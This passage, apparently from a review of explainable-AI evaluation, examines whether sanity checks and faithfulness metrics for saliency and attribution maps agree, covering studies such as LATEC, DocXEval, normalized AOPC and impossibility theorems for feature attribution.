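A method's result also depends on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored each combination on a visual checklist of how the maps responded to random weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, with or without SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backprop scored 1. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backprop to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient there, which explains its good score.

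The study used only 15 images per combination. Its test had no cutoff, which made the results hard to judge. The discussion counts every combination as a pass, but the captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. After randomization, Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high even as the pattern shifted across the image.

### Noise and surviving structure

The most detailed criticism is of using similarity scores to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, began with a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated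 Gradients. But when the networks' weights were randomized, Guided Backprop's maps changed far less than those of the gradient methods, so it ranked below them. Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their mathematical arguments can be checked independently.

One argument concerns SSIM. For each pair of matching patches, SSIM compares the average scores and multiplies the result by a factor that compares the patterns:

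$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two maps' scores within the patch, and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero, so noise gets almost the best possible score. A gradient map is deterministic for a given network and image, but in deep networks it varies so erratically that it behaves like noise. A slight change to the weights might alter it almost as much as full randomization does, and the original test has no control for this. In the published version, Binder and colleagues warn that researchers who tune a method to do well on the test may choose a noisier one.

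They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. The network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower, trained layers and $g$ is the upper, randomized ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, then neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map gives the lake a low score both before and after randomization.

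Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain equally many activations, and every activation in the first is at least $K$ times as large as any in the second. With random weights, the chance that the second group outweighs a positive contribution from the first is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan K,$$

or about 3% for $K = 10$. Some networks have a further source of stability in skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map ought to change little in that case.

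These arguments explain why the similarity shouldn't fall to zero, but not why a map would hardly change. Sixt and colleagues ran another test that avoids most of the difficulty. They left the trained network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The methods that ignored the later layers gave nearly the same map for both classes, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. Noise may have lowered the other methods' scores, but it can't explain why a map stays nearly the same when the class changes.

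Guided Backprop did well on blurred images, but a method can do well on a removal test without being specific to the class. Zheng and colleagues point out that Guided Backprop's highest-scored pixels activate many neurons, so covering them should disrupt almost any decision. They also dispute that strong activations preserve the maps. When they started from only the weakest 10% of active units in a high layer, they got practically the same map as from the strongest 10%.

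Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. As the noise argument predicts, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked less sensitive to randomization after averaging, while the result for Guided Backprop hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless much noise survived the averaging, noise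 accounts for only a small part of the difference between the methods.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. Randomizing the network makes its output less certain, so Hedström and colleagues expect it to raise the entropy of a faithful map.

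This changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backprop moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every network and dataset. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores. Hedström and colleagues report that the revised tests are generally more reliable than the original, though not in every setting.

However, Efficient MPRT doesn't measure where the highlights are, because a histogram records only how many pixels have each score. If randomization moved every highlight from a bird to the sky without changing the scores themselves, Efficient MPRT would still be zero. It therefore measures something different from the original test, and Guided Backprop's higher rank doesn't show that its earlier failure was a mistake.

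Every method's maps changed at least somewhat, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing the yes-or-no test. That standard is much looser than the one Adebayo and colleagues applied. A method that ignored the last layer would pass as long as its maps changed when the whole network was random.

In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failed sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify backpropagation, with Guided Backprop as their example. They attribute such faults to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Zheng and colleagues take a similar view and suggest reading these maps as a record of the image information that reaches each layer. In one of their examples, a network mistakes a magnifying glass for a bathtub. In maps computed from successively higher layers, the colors and background fade while a drain becomes more prominent. This suggests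 where the error came from, although a single chosen example can't establish how often the technique would help.

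## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Guided Backprop did better than the gradient when Binder and colleagues covered the top-ranked regions of photographs, but worse when they randomized the network. Those tests measure different things, so both results could be right. A conflict between two metrics of faithfulness matters more, because the choice of metric then partly determines which method wins.

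In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues measured how serious such conflicts are, using statistics that psychologists apply to exams and questionnaires. These statistics assess reliability, or whether a measurement gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable and still wrong, but one that shows a different weight every time can't be right. Unreliability therefore counts against a metric even when nobody has a correct saliency map.

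### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP whose scores are never negative, and used a Sobel edge detector as the control. They scored the maps with AOPC in both removal orders, replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also computed a single-pixel correlation by removing one pixel at a time and correlating the drop in confidence with the map's score for that pixel.

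Inter-rater reliability treats each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and asks whether the judges agree. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With this many images, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between two images picked at random. For five methods, a correlation of 0.5 results if, for example, the methods in first and third place swap and so do those in fourth and fifth.

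Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and replaced by the dataset's mean color. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Without it, alpha fell to 0.37, and with random colors as the fill it fell to 0.13. Alpha for the single-pixel correlation never exceeded 0.18.

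The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, and one method can be better than another on average without being better on every image. But when alpha is low, a published average is a poor guide to which method gives the most faithful map for a particular image.

Inter-method reliability measures whether different saliency methods score well on the same images. The average correlation ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel score to 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first. The high value is only partly good. It suggests that the score depends heavily on the image, probably because the network's confidence drops easily for some images, whichever method chooses the pixels to remove.

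The average rankings also conflicted. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input had the best AOPC with the mean-color fill and DeepSHAP had the best with random colors. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. The edge detector, a control with no access to the network, outscored established attribution methods, including DeepSHAP, which came third, and gradient times input, which came last.

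Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. First, painting over an edge with a flat color changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so maps that concentrate on edges do badly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. These maps do well when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, because they give low scores to large areas of even color, whose removal barely affects the network's output. The second cause affects gradient times input and DeepSHAP, which can give pixels negative scores. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first removes evidence against the class, which should raise the network's confidence, but that confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where it was 80% or less, both methods did better than random.

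Internal consistency means that two metrics agree about a single method's maps. The table gives their rank correlations across images, using the mean-color fill unless stated otherwise.

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
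| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC in the two removal orders | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC with mean and random colors, most relevant first | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics generally did not measure the same thing. A good map has a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are perturbed first and a low one when the least relevant are perturbed first. So if the table uses plain AOPC values, a negative correlation would mean that the two orders agree, and DeepSHAP's 0.77 is the worst conflict in the third row. Images on which the model's confidence drops easily would explain this conflict, since they give a high AOPC in either order. Maps for frog images fit this pattern, scoring better than those for other classes in one order and worse in the other.

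Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset. They stress that their results show that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) extended the finding to more metrics and several image datasets. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) reported disagreement on tabular data.

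### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets. The data are images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points), with three network designs for each kind. The 7,560 combinations produced 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics concern faithfulness, and the others measure how stable or simple a map is.

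The next table shows how six of the faithfulness metrics ranked four methods on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. Region perturbation is the patch-removal test of Samek and colleagues. LRP Attention combines LRP with a network's attention weights, so it works only on transformers, the network design behind most language models.

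| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 |

The metrics generally rate DeepSHAP as good and LIME as poor, but Occlusion can rank second or sixteenth, depending on which metric a researcher chooses.

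Klein and colleagues examined how common this is by testing whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks passed this test in a large majority of cases for DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines) and Kernel SHAP. They passed in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the significance level used. Failing the test is weak evidence that the ranks were random, however, because each test compared at most eleven ranks. The amount of disagreement hardly changed with the dataset or the network design.

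The faithfulness metrics fall into groups. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which all change pixels step by step, correlate positively with one another and with metrics that measure the correlation between a map's scores and changes in the output. ROAD correlates negatively with this group, although it too removes pixels in order of importance. Its designers wanted to reduce distribution shift, and Klein and colleagues suggest that such metrics rank methods differently because they were built to correct a fault in earlier ones. They warn that a study using several metrics from one group can seem thorough while repeating much the same measurement.

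They also found that faithfulness metrics diverge most when a metric and a method work in a similar way. Their main example is Occlusion, which covers square regions of an image, as the region perturbation metric does. If the squares are the same size and don't overlap, the metric almost repeats the method's computation. Occlusion ranks third under region perturbation but does much worse under metrics that remove small groups of pixels, because it can't score individual pixels precisely.

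This explanation is plausible, but the two metrics also differed in fill value and stopping point. LATEC's region perturbation filled the patches with random noise, while pixel flipping used black. On ImageNet, region perturbation covered only ten patches of 14 by 14 pixels, about 4% of the image. These differences can change the ranking of methods on their own, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Occlusion's advantage comes from the shared squares.

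LATEC disagrees with ROAR as well. ROAR rated the VarGrad version of Integrated Gradients far above the plain one. LATEC, which didn't include ROAR among its metrics, found an average faithfulness score of 0.390 for the plain method and 0.384 for the VarGrad version. ROAR's bias toward smooth maps may account for some of the disagreement.

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) make the broader claim that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion do not usually agree. Their evidence is weaker because they assembled the rankings from separate studies. The ROAR and ROAD results are for gradient methods, partly on satellite images and climate data, while the insertion and deletion results are for relatives of Grad-CAM. Since the methods differ between the two groups, the rankings can't show whether the metrics would agree on the same maps. The patterns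 within each group are more useful. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input often scored low on ROAR and ROAD, and ScoreCAM usually scored well on insertion and deletion.

### Which rankings are stable

A single metric can rank attribution methods differently when its settings change. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and computed deletion scores with many fills. The deletion ranking changed considerably from one fill to another, while the insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 fills.

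The insertion ranking may be stable for the wrong reason. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that, whatever the fill, the best-scoring maps are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. The deletion score mostly accumulates on images closer to the training data, so the deletion ranking could be more relevant even though it is unstable.

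Picard and colleagues also show that, for a linear model $f = \sum_i w_ix_i + b$, the fill can determine which attribution method scores best. Replacing a feature with zero removes $w_ix_i$ from the output, so methods that return this product, such as gradient times input, give the best rankings. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best with that fill. The products and the weights are the two correct attributions from the investment example.

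Blücher and colleagues proposed a combined score to make rankings depend less on the fill. Picard and colleagues tested it with more methods and fills and found that it did not fully solve the problem.

Agreement can also depend on the dataset. ROAD's two removal orders agreed fairly well on CIFAR-10. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used ROAD to rank eight methods on two other combinations of dataset and network, in both removal orders. The rankings did not correlate consistently between these cases, so good agreement on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee agreement elsewhere.

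In LATEC, by contrast, Klein and colleagues saw only small differences between the rankings on different datasets within each kind of data, and most methods kept similar places on different networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the relatives of Grad-CAM. Averaging could explain why the two findings differ, because LATEC compares ranks averaged over many metrics, which cancels some of the variation in a single metric's rankings. Even the average ranks changed between kinds of data. Expected Gradients led on images and was among the best on three-dimensional scans, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8 out of 14.

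### Where metrics do agree

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from models that read forms, receipts and reports. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tested 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models. Most of the models combine a document's text, layout and page image. Five faithfulness metrics had strong rank correlations with one another: AOPC, the area between the curves for the two removal orders, two scores that correlate a map with changes in the output, and sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds when only the top-ranked features remain. Sensitivity-n, which also compares scores with changes in the output, correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. The pattern was largely the same for classifying documents, labeling their parts and answering questions about them.

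The agreement between AOPC and sufficiency is notable because, on photographs, removing features and keeping them often give conflicting results. But some agreement among the metrics was built in, because AOPC and the area between the curves share the curve for removing the most relevant features first, and the two correlation scores are based on the same idea. Saifullah and colleagues also scored every map in the same units, whole words and image patches, and used the same fills for all the metrics, whereas in LATEC both varied from metric to metric. Standardizing the units and fills probably removed much of the disagreement. If so, some of the conflict in earlier studies came from settings rather than from the ideas behind the metrics.

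Saifullah and colleagues also used the same fills for the attribution methods as for the metrics. Occlusion and feature ablation, which score features by removing them, were among the methods that scored best on faithfulness. The metrics may all favor methods that remove features as they do, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right.

Two more metrics in the study did not agree with any other. The monotonicity score is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed, and 0 otherwise. It was nearly always 0, because a little noise is enough to break the pattern. Infidelity measures the squared error when a map's scores are used to predict how the output responds to random changes in the input. It was almost the same for most methods. A metric that gives most methods nearly the same score can't rank them consistently, and Saifullah and colleagues judged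 both metrics unsuitable for their setting. Many differences in rank on the other metrics were not statistically significant either, so two metrics could order those methods differently by chance.

The amount of agreement also depends on what a study pools. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns an explanation into a simple predictor and scores how closely it reproduces the model's output. The article then correlates this score with established metrics:

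| Established metric | All datasets, models and data splits pooled | Within one combination |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |

When the results are pooled, the new score seems to agree well with faithfulness correlation and hardly at all with infidelity. Within one combination, it agrees about equally with both. The within-combination results, in the second column, are more relevant to someone choosing a method, who usually has one model and one dataset. The 2026 studies do not give a single figure for how well faithfulness metrics agree. Close variants with matched settings correlate strongly, while correlations between different kinds of metric range from moderate to none.

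### Language models

Removal metrics for text delete or hide words instead of pixels. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that these metrics can also contradict one another, and proposed a way to compare them. The diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that it gives explanation $u$ a better score than $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, the practical version compares real explanations with random ones. That is a low bar. Two metrics could both clear it and still disagree about Integrated Gradients and LIME.

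Soft removal metrics for language models have an additional problem. They treat a word's score as the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. Suppose one map scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives the squares of those numbers. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.94. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by raising all the scores $s_i$ of an $m$-word text to a power $a$, chosen so that

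$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the same target share of words for every method.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but removing and keeping words still give different results. Huang and Chan introduced a method called Grad-ELLM together with the corrected metrics. On versions of the language models Llama and Mistral, it did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves a related result about three metrics, infidelity and the standard removing and keeping scores for text. For any two of them, there is a case in which they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases arise in practice.

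*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to language models' written explanations of their answers to ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Each metric gives a pass or a fail, and their results differed on 48% of the questions on average, ranging from 36% for a Mistral model to 54% for the larger of two Llama models. If each metric passed half the explanations, independently of the other, their results would differ 50% of the time.

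## What the disagreement means

Faithfulness metrics might conflict for three main reasons. The first is measurement error. On this view, faithfulness is a single property, and the metrics would measure it properly with better fill values, normalization or retraining. The second is that the concept is underspecified, so each metric tests a different claim that someone could make from a map. The third is that a list of scores can't answer some of the questions people use it to answer, whichever metric they choose. Which explanation is correct determines whether researchers should repair the metrics, choose a metric for each use, or stop using attribution maps for some purposes.

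### Measurement error

The best evidence for measurement error comes from corrections that reduced the disagreement. For example, two removal orders had produced unrelated rankings on CIFAR-10, but the rankings agreed fairly well with ROAD's less conspicuous fill.

Huang and Chan provide a clearer case. They corrected soft removal metrics so that the same share of words is kept for every method. Before the correction, on film reviews classified by a Llama model, a map of random scores kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient kept about 20. On a metric of how well the model preserves its output when it sees mostly high-scored words, the random map ranked second of eight methods, ahead of all the established ones. After the correction, it ranked last of nine.

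However, the corrected metrics still disagreed. Averaged over five datasets, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first of nine on Llama when the test removed high-scored words, but seventh when it kept them. The random map still beat three real methods on the removal test. Either the metrics have further flaws or removing and keeping words measure different things.

Normalization corrects another error, in which AOPC scores equally correct maps differently on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second, and in both models they are the correct attribution. When the most important features are removed first, the correct map gets an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which relies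 mostly on one feature.

Interactions also change the possible scores. With all inputs at 1, no ranking can score outside 0.325 to 0.6 on the model $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$, where $\lor$ means "or". If "and" replaces "or", the range becomes 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst ranking for the second model outscores the best ranking for the first. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve:

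$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correct maps for the two linear models now both score 1. Trained language models also differ in their highest achievable AOPC, which averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared AOPC across models, and showed that normalization can change which model appears to have the more faithful explanations.

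But normalization can't resolve most of the conflicts between metrics. For a given model and input, it subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it never changes which of two maps scores better. It can reorder methods only by changing how much each input counts in the average.

If measurement error alone explained the disagreement, metrics should converge as researchers remove the errors, and on the correct answer where one is known. AttributionLab's hand-built network partly tests this. Its erratic responses to unfamiliar colors made insertion and deletion agree less with the correct ranking of methods, as this explanation predicts. But agreement was only moderate even without the erratic responses, so something else was also causing disagreement.

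### An underspecified concept

Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that researchers had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. They described a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and pointed out that tests of such claims assume the parts contribute independently. Interactions between features violate that assumption and also cause deletion and insertion to disagree.

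Later that year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness itself "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor sees only those words. The highlights are faithful by the usual standard because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the choice of words, for instance by highlighting the start of a review for "positive" and the end for "negative".

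To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one classifier of film reviews, the network guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained information about the decision, although this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg listed eight claims that a highlight might express, for example that the marked words support the decision, that they are enough to reach it, or that they include everything that influenced it. Which claim a reader should be able to rely on depends on what the highlight is for.

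*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, develops this view into a way of comparing metrics. It writes each metric in the same form, called the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicted. The functional has three parts. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with $x$, and each comparison is labeled $\omega$. The rule $\ell$ determines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favor. Finally, $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, including these six:

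| Metric | Altered inputs | Favorable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Output changes by the amount the map predicts | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Output falls more when the replaced features have higher scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Output falls | Single comparison |
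| AOPC | Top features removed, in growing numbers | Output falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Output stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored to a blurred image, in growing numbers | Output is high | Weighted mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in which inputs they compare. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also differ in which response they count as favorable.

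### Three metrics and three winners

Two metrics are *rank-non-equivalent* if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations that they rank in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If $\phi$ is the list of scores in a map and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{T} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

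the average squared error of the map's predictions, so lower is better. The other two metrics evaluate a selected set of features $R$, such as the highest-scored ones:

$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected features and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

The example model has four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 20. Setting one feature to zero lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, while keeping only 2 and 3 gives 7, only 3 and 4 gives 6, and only 1 and 4 gives 5. Infidelity tests removing one feature at a time, and the other metrics use the two highest-scored features.

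| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each metric. The first map gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features are almost useless without the others. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't especially strange. Measurement error can't explain the conflict either, because all the scores are exact and use the same baseline.

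Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without knowing what it claims. Highlighted words might mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and a map of scores doesn't show which. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that each attribution method relies on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. The question of which of two maps is correct usually has no answer until someone specifies those choices.

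Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the metrics share one standard of accuracy, the model's behavior, and differ only in the details. Their evidence here is weaker, because the functional covers only metrics based on a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model, and would also leave out the weight randomization test. Someone who held that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation passes through it would reject all eight metrics. That dispute would be about what faithfulness is, and choosing a metric for each use wouldn't settle it.

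### Choosing a metric for credit denials

If the concept is underspecified, knowing an explanation's purpose should help determine the right metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this on credit denials. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation, and they use the equivalence to examine the choices behind the procedure.

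The law's purpose favors a reference applicant near the cutoff, because a notice should tell people where they fell short of approval. One of the regulator's example methods compares them with applicants at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrate the procedure with a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor.

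It is less clear how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley value gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice listing the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

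Ranking factors by their individual effects would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear important. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. The purpose of the notice therefore narrowed one choice but left the other unresolved, so this example only partly supports the idea that context can settle which metric to use.

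### A limit on what attribution can say

A map may be unable to support even a precisely stated claim. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study whether someone can use a map to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might want to know whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark.

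Their theorems apply to methods that are linear and satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and compare

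$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = \min(4x,\; 3 - 2x).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $x$ raises f and lowers g, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which model they have. A score of zero is also ambiguous, since a function can rise from its baseline value and be falling steeply when it returns to that value at $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

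The general theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighborhood of $x$ that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that neighborhood with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks with ReLUs usually satisfy the second assumption. Suppose a user must then decide between two behaviors, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. For any decision rule,

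$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing the first behavior and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognizing the second, both in the worst case. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction or size of the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all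 the methods did about as well as guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, so they are weak evidence about the larger regions that people usually look for in a heatmap.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature.
- If the model is linear, all the methods they tested recover its behavior exactly.
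- Methods that are not complete and linear, such as RISE, fall outside the theorem, although Bilodeau and colleagues knew of no proof of when such methods are reliable.
- Users can query the model directly. In one example with a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 queries detect sensitivity to the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

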